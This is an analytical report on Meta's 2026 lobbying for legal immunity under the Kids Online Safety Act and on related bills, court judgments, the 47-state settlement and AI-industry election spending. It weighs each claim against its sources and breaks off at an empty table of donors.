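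### Meta's immunity clause

In July 2026 Issue One accused Meta of trying to insert "total legal immunity" for child-safety and privacy claims into the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). The best independent evidence is a Reuters story, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), for which Reuters reviewed the proposed wording and spoke to one unnamed source. The clause would make online companies "immune from suit or liability under state law" for claims of loss relating to the online safety or privacy of people under 18. Adjacent language would preempt state laws on the same subjects. The source said Meta had offered to drop its opposition to KOSA in return.

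Meta did not deny any of this. Its spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, said the clause "does not extinguish existing lawsuits, nor does it represent blanket immunity", and would replace "patchwork state legislation" with uniform national standards. Julia Duncan of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, told Reuters that the clause would end every suit still pending when the law took effect. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since Meta is a defendant and the association's members earn fees from such suits.

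The words Reuters quoted favour Duncan. Immunity "from suit" normally requires a judge to dismiss a case before trial, and the quoted passage has no exception for cases already filed. One sentence would have been enough to create that exception if Meta wanted to leave existing suits alone. Reuters did not publish the whole text, however, so an exception could appear elsewhere in it. Otway may also have been relying on the general rule that American courts do not apply a new law to past conduct unless Congress clearly tells them to.

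The clause covers only liability under state law, so Issue One's description of total immunity from "state and federal lawsuits" is too broad. A claim under a federal law, such as the 1998 act that protects young children's data, could still go ahead. This would help few of the plaintiffs, because families and school districts mostly rely on state law even when they sue in federal court.

A spokesperson for Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who sponsors KOSA, told Reuters, "We have not seen that proposed language and would never consider it." *Don't let Big Tech turn a children's safety bill into corporate immunity*, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, also objected, arguing that people should keep the right to hold powerful companies accountable in court.

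Reuters did not report when Meta first proposed the clause, so Meta may have been responding to the thousands of pending suits rather than to the two verdicts. Meta also fought new liability in the states, lobbying against a California bill with fines of up to $1 million per child (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta tries to limit liabilities in child harm cases*).

### What immunity would have meant for the two cases

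K.G.M.'s case would probably have ended before trial if the clause had been law. She sued under California law for negligence and failure to warn, she sought compensation for a loss, and the harm began when she was a child. The distinction between design and content, which kept Section 230 from blocking her case, would not have helped her because the clause would have covered claims about either.

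New Mexico's case might have survived. It concerned children's safety and was brought under a state law, the Unfair Practices Act, but the clause covers claims "for loss". New Mexico could have argued that the clause did not apply because the $375 million is a civil penalty, which punishes a company instead of compensating someone for a loss. Meta could have replied that the clause's wording was very broad, or that the preemption language next to it blocked the case.

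The clause could therefore have ended the case that produced $6 million in damages but not the one that produced $375 million. That would still have been a good result for Meta, because the thousands of private suits like K.G.M.'s were the bigger financial risk. Both verdicts could be appealed, and a case on appeal is still pending. If Duncan is right about pending suits, Meta and Google might have escaped K.G.M.'s award.

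### The gun makers' law of 2005

Gun makers had already won this kind of protection from Congress. Beginning in 1998 with New Orleans and Chicago, dozens of cities and counties sued them, many arguing that careless marketing and distribution supplied criminals with guns. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their products. The act also required courts to dismiss such pending suits immediately, which prevented the kind of disagreement that Otway and Duncan had.

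The act was still protecting American gun companies in June 2025, when the Supreme Court unanimously relied on it to block a suit by Mexico against Smith & Wesson and others.

The act has exceptions that would have mattered to both plaintiffs who beat Meta. People can still sue a gun company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let families of Sandy Hook school shooting victims use this exception to sue Remington over its advertising, under the state's unfair trade practices law. Remington's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022. New Mexico sued Meta under a similar state law. The gun act also allows some suits over defective design, as long as the harm did not result from a crime. K.G.M. sued over the design of Instagram and YouTube, including their endless feeds, which could harm her without anyone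 committing a crime.

As quoted, Meta's clause had neither exception. It was also broader because the gun makers' law mainly protects companies from liability for what criminals do, while Meta's clause would also have covered harm from using a product as the company intended.

The gun makers had political advantages that Meta lacks. Millions of gun owners cared about the industry's survival, and the National Rifle Association could mobilise them. The companies could also argue that legal costs might ruin them even if they won every case, which is hard for a company as rich as Meta to argue.

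Even with these advantages, the gun makers failed at first. In March 2004 senators attached an extension of the federal assault weapons ban to an earlier version of the bill. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the Senate rejected it 90–8. The final bill passed the Senate 65–31 the next year. Meta, by contrast, was trying to add immunity to a popular bill. The bill's sponsors could refuse the clause and keep the bill, but they would then lose Meta's offer to stop opposing it.

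### The Kids Online Safety Act and the KIDS Act

The House and Senate disagreed about how much responsibility platforms should bear. Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sponsored KOSA in the Senate. The House bill, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, was a compromise between Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat. The bill merges provisions from 14 earlier proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms* (2026).

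| | Kids Online Safety Act | KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber | Senate | House |
| Main backers | Blackburn and Blumenthal | Guthrie and Pallone |
| What platforms must do | Take reasonable care to prevent harms such as anxiety and depression from compulsive use | Have reasonable policies against violence, sexual abuse, financial harm and drug sales |
| Progress in 2026 | Approved in committee on 5 August | Passed the House 267–117 on 29 June |

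KOSA's "duty of care" is close to the legal theory behind the Los Angeles verdict. It would apply to infinite scrolling, notifications and appearance-altering photo filters, all of which K.G.M. said had harmed her. The House's KIDS Act leaves out this duty and focuses on dangers such as abuse and drug dealing, which are closer to the issues in New Mexico's case. A company worried about more verdicts like K.G.M.'s would therefore have good reason to prefer the KIDS Act.

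Technology companies were divided over KOSA. Snap, Microsoft and X had endorsed it by early 2024, and Apple did so in 2025. Apple and Microsoft had less to lose than Meta because they don't get most of their revenue from a social media feed, but Snap and X do.

Some opponents of these bills also criticise the industry. Joe Mullin argues in Techdirt that the KIDS Act would push services to check everyone's age, even though its KOSA section includes a disclaimer that it does not require this. The bill sets different age rules for different services, and he expects companies to check ages across their whole platforms because of the legal risk. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has criticised both bills but wants Congress to set a national standard so that courts and states do not set many different ones.

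The Senate Commerce Committee voted unanimously to approve the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. The committee approved three other bills with it. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the four bills together address addictive design and AI chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

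As of 26 August the Senate had not scheduled a vote on KOSA, according to Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026). That day Meta announced a settlement with most of the states, and Blackburn and Blumenthal responded by calling for KOSA to become law before the end of the year. They pointed out that the settlement's safeguards covered only Facebook and Instagram. The settlement gave Meta a new reason to accept some federal rules, because the company was about to restrict teenagers' use of its apps while TikTok and YouTube had not agreed to do the same.

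Stefan Turkheimer of the Rape, Abuse and Incest National Network, which supports stronger protections for children, told Roll Call that Congress was "running out of runway". If the two chambers did not agree on one text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to start again.

### Whether the House bill would block lawsuits

The KIDS Act contains its own preemption language, which critics say would make it harder to sue over design. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said it would have prevented the landmark cases in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Pallone replied that the language explicitly protects states' power to pass and enforce stronger laws, including those with a duty of care.

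Both could be right, because Pallone was talking about laws that state legislatures pass, while K.G.M. relied on California's general law of negligence, which judges developed over many years and not specifically for social media. A clause that protects a state's child-safety statute might not protect a negligence suit. The platforms' lawyers would certainly raise the question, and a court would have to decide it.

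If Cantwell is right, the House bill would give Meta some of the legal protection it sought in KOSA without using the word "immunity." Axios does not report that Meta or any other company wrote the language, so the similarity is not evidence that lobbying produced it. After the verdicts, opponents of preemption also had an argument they lacked in 2025. "The Senate is not interested in having these cases preempted," Cantwell said.

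### Preemption of state AI laws

Technology companies were asking Congress to override state AI laws well before the verdicts. In summer 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Senator Markey's office, 2025). That November, a letter from Markey's office urged Democrats to stop a second attempt, backed by President Trump, to pass the ban in the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed. Three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson and Blackburn, had blocked the original proposal and welcomed the second defeat, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*.

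By June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating with the White House over a package that would preempt some state AI laws and include child-safety measures. Axios reports that preemption had little chance in Congress without protections for children. Blackburn insisted on keeping the duty of care. Her fellow sponsor Blumenthal feared that the White House would ally with the technology companies and weaken the bill. Cantwell objected to tying child safety to "bad AI policy".

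Parents who had lost children also worried about the link. More than 70 families went to Congress in April 2026, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *$653 million in Campaign Contributions, Armies of Lobbyists*. One was Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, who said that an AI chatbot had sexually exploited her 13-year-old daughter before the girl's suicide. Montoya had been campaigning for protections in Colorado and feared that a federal law could override them. Whether it would do so depends on the exceptions Congress writes.

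In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft called the Great American AI Act, which would allow the federal government to preempt state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers feared losing the power to limit AI's worst effects. Because AI changes quickly, even a temporary ban could outlast the technology a state wanted to regulate.

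Companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would slow American developers down. At a discussion covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute similarly warned that a patchwork of laws could disrupt innovation. A single national standard would be simpler, but its effect on safety depends on how strict it is. A ban on state laws with no federal rules to replace them would not set a standard.

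The Tech Oversight Project claims that Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft all want "blanket" preemption. Broadband Breakfast says, more mildly, that the large companies want federal standards that would override state law. Companies that share this aim can still disagree about what the federal rules should require.

Anthropic asked for both more regulation and preemption. In October 2026 it circulated a draft bill that would require outside evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department, to assess the most advanced models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The bill went further than the White House, which had backed voluntary self-policing in September.

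But the draft would override some state laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Anthropic had endorsed in 2025. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if there was an imminent and foreseeable danger that it would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

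Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already in the House. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to block than under current law. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the company would revise its preemption language and reconsider the thresholds. Anthropic wanted outside testing that other companies might not welcome, but it also wanted limits on what the states and the federal government could do. Its position is a good reason not to sort companies into supporters and opponents of regulation.

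The campaign for preemption was at least nine months old when the New Mexico jury decided, so the verdicts cannot explain why companies wanted it. The verdicts may have made preemption harder to achieve, since Cantwell cited the court cases as a reason to oppose it in the KIDS Act. Congress had still not settled the question in October, when Anthropic was circulating its draft. The companies still had Trump's executive order of December 2025, which set up the task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to make some federal broadband funding conditional on states not having AI laws that the administration considered onerous. That put pressure on the states, but their laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or the states changed them.

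### Zuckerberg's advisory post

Zuckerberg was appointed to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Issue One, which placed the appointment hours after both verdicts, gets the council's name wrong. AI is only part of the council's work. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists the first 13 members, including specialists in nuclear energy and quantum computing.

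The timing is also partly wrong. The New Mexico verdict came the day before the announcement, but news of the appointment came out before news of the Los Angeles verdict. Sharon Goldman's *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (2026), in Fortune, is time-stamped 12:43 p.m. Eastern time on 25 March. The Washington Examiner's *Jury finds Meta and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction case* (2026) is time-stamped 1:43 p.m. Huamani and Ortutay's *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026), an Associated Press story on the PBS website, is time-stamped 1:50 p.m.

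Time stamps show when a story was published, which may be later than the event. But reporters had waited through nine days of deliberations for the Los Angeles verdict and are unlikely to have taken an hour to report it. The White House almost certainly announced the appointment before the verdict was public, and therefore not in response to it.

The council advises the president and other officials on technology policy, according to Nextgov's *Trump names CEOs, nuclear fusion founders and Nobel laureate* (2026). It cannot make rules, but Issue One is right that a seat gives Zuckerberg regular access to the people who can. Google, the other defendant, also had a link to the council because its co-founder Sergey Brin joined on the same day.

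Spending was a poor predictor of who got a seat. Sharon Goldman notes that the list included no one from Microsoft, which spends about $10 million a year on federal lobbying, and left out OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also left out Elon Musk, the largest donor of the 2024 election, who had since quarrelled with Trump. Money may have influenced the other choices, but these absences show that it did not guarantee a seat.

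### The cancelled appearances before the Senate

The evidence for the hearing claim is better, although it comes from one news organisation. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had invited the heads of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech CEOs Summoned to Congress Again to Testify on Social Media Risk*, his committee originally planned the hearing for 23 June and titled it "Is This Social Media's Big Tobacco Moment?" Issue One gives the date as July.

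Politico, citing five sources, reported that the White House had helped Zuckerberg and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, avoid the hearing (summarised in the Washington Examiner's *Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai reportedly spared from tough Senate hearing*). Grassley agreed to hear from lower-ranking executives, and in return the administration would back his package of bills against online child exploitation and "sextortion" (blackmail using sexual images).

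Issue One left out what Grassley got from the deal, which was presidential support for laws he wanted in return for giving up two prominent witnesses. The trade may have been bad for the public, but it was not simply a favour to two companies. Roll Call (2026) reported in May that the chief executives had been invited but had not agreed to come. Grassley might have needed subpoenas to make them appear.

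However, the bills Grassley wanted were easy for the platforms to accept. His *Prepared Statement by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2026), for a May hearing about the verdicts, lists several, including the Stop Sextortion Act and the Sentencing Accountability for Exploitation Act. These would mainly punish people who abuse or coerce children, and would do little to change how Instagram or YouTube works. They had also made progress without the White House. Roll Call reports that Grassley's committee approved three of his bills in February. If Politico is right, the companies' leaders avoided hours of hostile questions on television in exchange for supporting such bills.

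Issue One goes too far in claiming that this "shielded" the executives from public scrutiny in Congress. On 16 July Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that his subcommittee was investigating whether Meta and its executives had made false or misleading statements to Congress (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). Grassley was also pressing Meta over an allegation that it had dismissed two whistleblowers who had helped his committee. Letters like these attract less attention than a chief executive testifying under oath, but they kept Meta under investigation. Issue One also refers to "misstatements" as if they were established, when Hawley was still investigating whether there had been any.

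### Access and what money can buy

Zuckerberg's seat on the council and his absence from the hearing are evidence of access. To show that Meta bought them, Issue One would need more evidence, such as a record of an official acting because of a payment, or a pattern in which companies that paid more got more. The president might have wanted the heads of America's largest technology companies as advisers whatever they spent, and he might have wanted to protect the companies because he thought they were important to competition with China.

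Meta spent more on federal lobbying in 2026 than any other technology company, yet it could not get its immunity clause accepted or stop KOSA in committee. Anthropic spent record amounts while in court against the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk. Lau and colleagues report that in October the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security incidents. The FTC later sought testimony from Anthropic's executives.

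The FTC decided in January 2026 to appeal its antitrust loss to Meta, when it could have let the case end. The appeal is one of the important exceptions to the Tech Oversight Project's claim that the Trump administration has dropped or settled major investigations into every large technology company.

Access to congressional leaders can be valuable even when nobody can show that money bought it, and it was very uneven. The families who visited Congress in April had tried for months to meet the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and left without a meeting, according to the Tech Oversight Project. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg leaving a meeting in the office of John Thune, the Senate majority leader, on 26 March, the day after the Los Angeles verdict. Three months later, Reuters still counted Thune among KOSA's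 supporters.

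## June to December 2026: later judgments, settlements and appeals

By the end of October 2026, judgments and settlements against Meta totalled at least $38 billion, about 100 times its $379 million share of the March verdicts. A New Mexico penalty over Facebook users' privacy makes up about two-thirds of the total, though it may be reduced on appeal. Most of the rest is a settlement with 47 states over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

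### The Los Angeles cases after the first verdict

Judge Kuhl refused in June to overturn the K.G.M. verdict, and Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The appeal could settle, at least in California's courts, whether Section 230 protects features such as infinite scroll.

No other jury had decided a case like hers by early November. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two plaintiffs due for trial settled or dropped their claims. Two teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were next. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and the other platforms at about nine, and they blamed autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use.

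TikTok and YouTube settled with both teenagers before the trial. Jury selection began on 28 October. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before that and with K.D.B. two days after. Snap, the last remaining defendant, announced settlements on 2 November, ending the trial, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th-Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

The first school district's case in the federal court in Oakland also ended in settlements. The defendants had picked it to go first from among hundreds of districts' suits, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), but Google, TikTok, Snap and finally Meta had all settled by 21 May. The next district, Tucson Unified in Arizona, is due to go to trial in January 2027.

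Companies presumably choose test cases they think they can win, so settling this one suggests that the defendants were wary of juries after March. Settling may also have cost less than risking a second large verdict, which would raise the price of settling every other suit. The settlements leave K.G.M.'s $6 million as the only jury award in the litigation over individual users' injuries.

### New Mexico's public nuisance ruling

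On 6 August Judge Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance in New Mexico and ordered it to pay $567 million. With the jury's $375 million, Meta owed $942 million in the case (Ortutay and Yu, 2026, *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory*). The state had asked for a fund of $953 million (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*).

The largest part of the fund, $420 million, is for treating young people. Another $90 million is for screening and assessment, according to Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*. That leaves $57 million for prevention, public awareness and other costs over five years.

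The $567 million has a different legal basis from the jury's penalty, although news reports called it a fine. Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay it to repair the damage, whereas the jury was punishing the company for past conduct. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the order to paying for an environmental cleanup. An appeal over the fund will therefore probably focus on whether Meta caused the damage and what the repair should cost.

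Biedscheid found that problematic social media use is a cause of a youth mental health crisis in New Mexico. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court judgment cites a suicide rate among the state's adolescents that was 31 percent higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013, and a survey in which persistent sadness or hopelessness among high school students was 16 percent higher in 2023 than in 2013. These trends are poor evidence against Meta by themselves, because many other things changed in those years. The judgment acknowledges other influences on young people's mental health, including abuse, neglect and community violence.

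Meta's own research is better evidence. According to an internal presentation from August 2022, 18.3 percent of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use. A 2020 presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer visits and less time on the app. The two presentations support the claim that Meta knew many teenagers overused Instagram and knew of one way to reduce their use, but they do not show how much mental illness in New Mexico resulted from that overuse.

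The changes Biedscheid ordered fell well short of what the state wanted. New Mexico had asked for fundamental changes to addictive features, better age verification and safer default settings. Ortutay and Yu report that Meta must instead:

- display banners and information screens about its safety features, and pay for an educational campaign;
- try to build a model within two years that predicts which users are under 13;
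- ask users it believes are under 13 for proof of age, and delete the personal information it has collected on children that young;
- help create a portal where school staff can report underage users;
- report to the court on its progress twice a year.

None of these would remove infinite scroll or autoplay. Biedscheid declined to require broader age checks, partly because federal law limits the data a company can collect from children under 13. He also thought it unfair to require the checks of Meta when its competitors didn't have to do them.

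The New Mexico Department of Justice called the ruling the first judgment to reject Meta's Section 230 defence, which is hard to reconcile with Kuhl's earlier rulings in Los Angeles. More plausibly, the department also called it the first ruling to make a social media company both pay for harm to children and change its platforms.

Meta said it would appeal. Its shares fell by less than half a percent after the ruling.

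### The settlement with 47 states

Separately from New Mexico, a group of states had been suing Meta in federal court since October 2023. They alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to make young people use them compulsively and had misled the public about the risks. They also accused it of collecting data from children under 13 in violation of the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. By August 2026 the case involved 29 states, and a trial of the first four states' claims began in Oakland on 18 August.

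Meta had told the court that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts told the Associated Press that such a sum was unlikely, if not impossible. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 August, in the second week of the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day as a consent judgment, a court order that both sides have agreed to.

The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) does not list Florida, New Mexico or Texas.

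Different announcements put the settlement at $12.1 billion, $17 billion and $18 billion. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026), from a trade publication on digital advertising, works out the total from the agreement's own payment schedules:

| Payment | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten guaranteed instalments | $11.66 billion | Approval of each state's own judgment |
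| Older claims over users' private data | $0.46 billion | None |
| States' legal and investigation costs | $0.08 billion | None |
| Ten further instalments | $5.02 billion | Rivals accept similar limits and costs |

Meta will therefore pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion. Meta's own figure is higher, at about $18 billion, possibly because it includes a separate agreement with Texas. *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026) reports that Meta settled with every state except Florida and New Mexico.

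#### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement restricts teenagers' use of Meta's apps far more than Biedscheid's order did three weeks earlier. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide like counts, turn off notifications at night and during school hours, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a chronological feed. An independent auditor will check compliance.

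The two-hour limit has large exceptions. Time spent messaging or watching videos at least 22 minutes long does not count towards it, so a teenager who has reached the limit can still watch a 25-minute video. Parents can also approve a longer limit.

The rules become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all adopt equivalent ones, with the overnight block then running from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. California's announcement says the daily limit would also fall to one hour, but PPC Land reports that this limit would apply to each app separately, with a maximum of two hours across all of them. A teenager who divides the time equally between Facebook and Instagram would still get two hours a day.

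Meta owes the last $5.02 billion only if two conditions involving its rivals are met within ten years. Snap, TikTok and YouTube must all come under similar time limits, whether through a settlement, a new law or their own choice. Any of them with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states at least as much as Meta's additional payment.

A law imposing time limits on every platform would meet only the first condition, so it would bind Meta's rivals without automatically costing Meta another $5 billion. C.J. Mahoney, Meta's chief legal officer, said the framework "will only work if all our peers join us". Court losses can therefore give a company a reason to lobby for regulation as well as against it.

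#### What the settlement left open

Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement ends the participating states' consumer protection and children's privacy claims. It does not end the suits by families, school districts and local governments, so Meta still had good reason to want its proposed immunity clause.

### New Mexico's $25 billion privacy penalty

On 21 October a different New Mexico judge, Francis Mathew, ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case unrelated to the child-safety verdict in March. The state had sued in 2021 over a personality quiz that harvested data from about 87 million Facebook profiles. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

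The state accused Facebook of misleading users about who could see their data and how it dealt with harmful posts. At trial, the state's lawyers cited a 2010 newspaper article in which Zuckerberg told users they had control over how Facebook shared their information. On 25 September, jurors found that 26 of 29 statements by the company and its leaders were misleading. They rejected the state's claims that Facebook had lied about removing harmful content, including misinformation about COVID-19.

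Mathew concluded that the deception was deliberate. After the scandal, Facebook promised to tell users when apps had misused their data, but it notified them about only two apps out of thousands, according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026). Apps linked to misuse had handled the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. Mathew also quoted a private email in which Zuckerberg wrote that users should get a chance to change their privacy settings, "but obviously don't encourage it".

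#### How the penalty became so large

Both New Mexico penalties came under the Unfair Practices Act, which allows up to $5,000 per violation. They differ so much mainly because the two juries counted violations differently.

| | Child-safety case | Privacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for counting | Teenagers who used the platform because they did not know the risks | People in New Mexico who may have seen a misleading statement |
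| Violations | 75,000 | 43.9 million |
| Average penalty per violation | $5,000 | About $570 |
| Total | $375 million | $25 billion |

In the privacy case, jurors multiplied the number of misleading statements by the number of people in the state who might have seen them. Their total comes to about 1.7 million people per statement. New Mexico had 1.4 million active Facebook users and 2.1 million residents in 2020, so the count must include many people who did not use Facebook. It also counts the same person up to 26 times.

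At $5,000 per violation, the penalties came to nearly $219.5 billion, more than Meta's revenue for 2025. Mathew held that state law would justify that sum but reduced it to $25 billion. New Mexico had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, down from the $62.85 billion maximum that Meta had disclosed to investors before the trial. Meta argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

The penalty also looks large compared with what other states received over the same scandal. The August settlement included $459 million for 48 jurisdictions' claims about users' private data, less than 2 percent of what Mathew awarded to New Mexico alone. The FTC's 2019 fine against Facebook was $5 billion for the whole country.

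#### The likely grounds for appeal

The method of counting is the weakest part of the judgment. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, said the penalty was most vulnerable because the state had not proved that particular people saw or relied on the statements (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026, *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*). Eric Goldman, who also criticised the Los Angeles verdict, asked how many times the same company can deceive the same person.

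If the answer to Goldman's question is once, and only active Facebook users count, the maximum penalty would be $7 billion (1.4 million users at $5,000 each), still twice what Meta proposed. Requiring proof that each person relied on a statement could reduce the total much further.

Meta also argues that the penalty violates its constitutional rights to due process and to protection from excessive fines. Ormerod thinks Meta could take those arguments to the US Supreme Court if it loses in New Mexico. But Daryl Lim, a law professor at Penn State, said the size of the penalty would not be enough to overturn it, because state law allows a penalty for each wilful violation.

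In its statement, Meta called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". That worry is reasonable for the parts of the case about how Facebook moderated posts, but it is a much weaker answer to the finding that the company made false promises about users' data, since consumer law routinely penalises false statements about a product.

Meta had announced an appeal by 30 October, but there was no report that it had filed one or that a court had suspended the judgment. Mathew postponed a decision on the state's request for an independent monitor. New Mexico's attorney general, Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years. Interest accrues at 15 percent a year during that time, so if Meta lost after three years, simple interest would add $11.25 billion.

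Meta's shares rose about 2 percent after the order. Investors may have expected a larger penalty or thought Meta would win its appeal, but the company was also due to publish its quarterly results that day, so the rise is weak evidence of either.

### Meta's liabilities, profit and lobbying

Meta made a profit of about $60 billion in 2025 and spent $26.29 million on federal lobbying, less than four hours' profit. The table compares its main liabilities with both figures. It uses the lower total for the states' settlement and leaves out interest, legal fees and the settlements with individual plaintiffs and school districts, whose amounts are unknown.

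| Liability | Amount | Compared with 2025 federal lobbying | Equivalent in 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 0.16 times | 37 minutes |
| New Mexico child-safety case | $942 million | 36 times | 6 days |
| States' settlement, minimum | $12.2 billion | 464 times | 74 days |
| New Mexico privacy case | $25 billion | 951 times | 152 days |
| Total | $38.1 billion | about 1,450 times | 232 days |

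The director of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, told Schuettler that $25 billion was "a drop in the bucket" for Meta, but it equals five months of the company's profit. Meta took a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than its $9.86 billion net income for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

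But Meta will not have to pay $38 billion at once. The guaranteed instalments to the states come to about $1.17 billion a year, or 2 percent of its 2025 profit. The company can afford that while it appeals the New Mexico judgments, which it may never have to pay in full.

These figures give Meta a strong financial motive to seek protection from Congress. Cutting the total by 1 percent would save $381 million, enough for more than 14 years of federal lobbying at the 2025 rate. Every three days, the privacy penalty alone accrues more interest than Meta budgets for federal lobbying in a year.

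But the table overstates how much a new law could save. Immunity from future suits would probably not release Meta from a settlement it has already signed. Meta's proposed clause covered only claims involving people under 18, while most of the $25 billion penalty concerns statements to Facebook users of all ages. Immunity would be most valuable against the thousands of suits still pending, whose cost is unknown.

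Meta's motive for political spending came before its losses, so the motive also cannot show that Meta spent more because of them. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) was already warning investors about the coming trials over young users.

Meta's federal lobbying spending also stayed almost level with the previous year's in the third quarter of 2026, when the company lost the public nuisance case, settled with the states and lost the privacy trial. If court losses led Meta to spend more on federal lobbying, the increase should have been easiest to see in that quarter.

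Meta could instead try to protect itself through elections or in state legislatures. It will have a reason to in New Mexico, where Torrez wants the legislature to revise the Unfair Practices Act in its next session. Inflation has eroded the value of the act's $5,000 maximum penalty for more than 50 years.

The $25 billion order came three weeks after the third quarter ended. Any effect on Meta's federal lobbying would first appear in its report for October to December, due in January 2027.

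## 2025 to November 2026: AI companies' and investors' money in federal elections

Donors had given or announced most, and possibly all, of the $190 million in Issue One's April report before the New Mexico jury reached its verdict on 24 March 2026. The largest traceable part belongs to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs and nonprofits that favours light regulation of AI. Its biggest donors were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. None of these donors was a defendant in either trial.

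### What made up the $190 million

Issue One gave no breakdown of the $190 million, but two sums that were already public add up to that amount. Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site. Tech Oversight's newsletter *Social Media’s Reckoning; AI Super PACs and Epstein Files Overlap*, online by 10 February 2026, reported that Meta had put $65 million into its own election groups.

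If Issue One added those two figures, the whole sum was in place at least six weeks before the first verdict. But the match may be a coincidence, because other combinations are possible. By mid-April, Leading the Future's network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In early March, Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards. With Meta's money, these sums total at least $225 million, so Issue One must have left some of this money out.

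Election filings give exact dates for some of the money. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists four contributions to its main super PAC, and its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March 2026 lists a fifth.

| Donor | Date | Amount |
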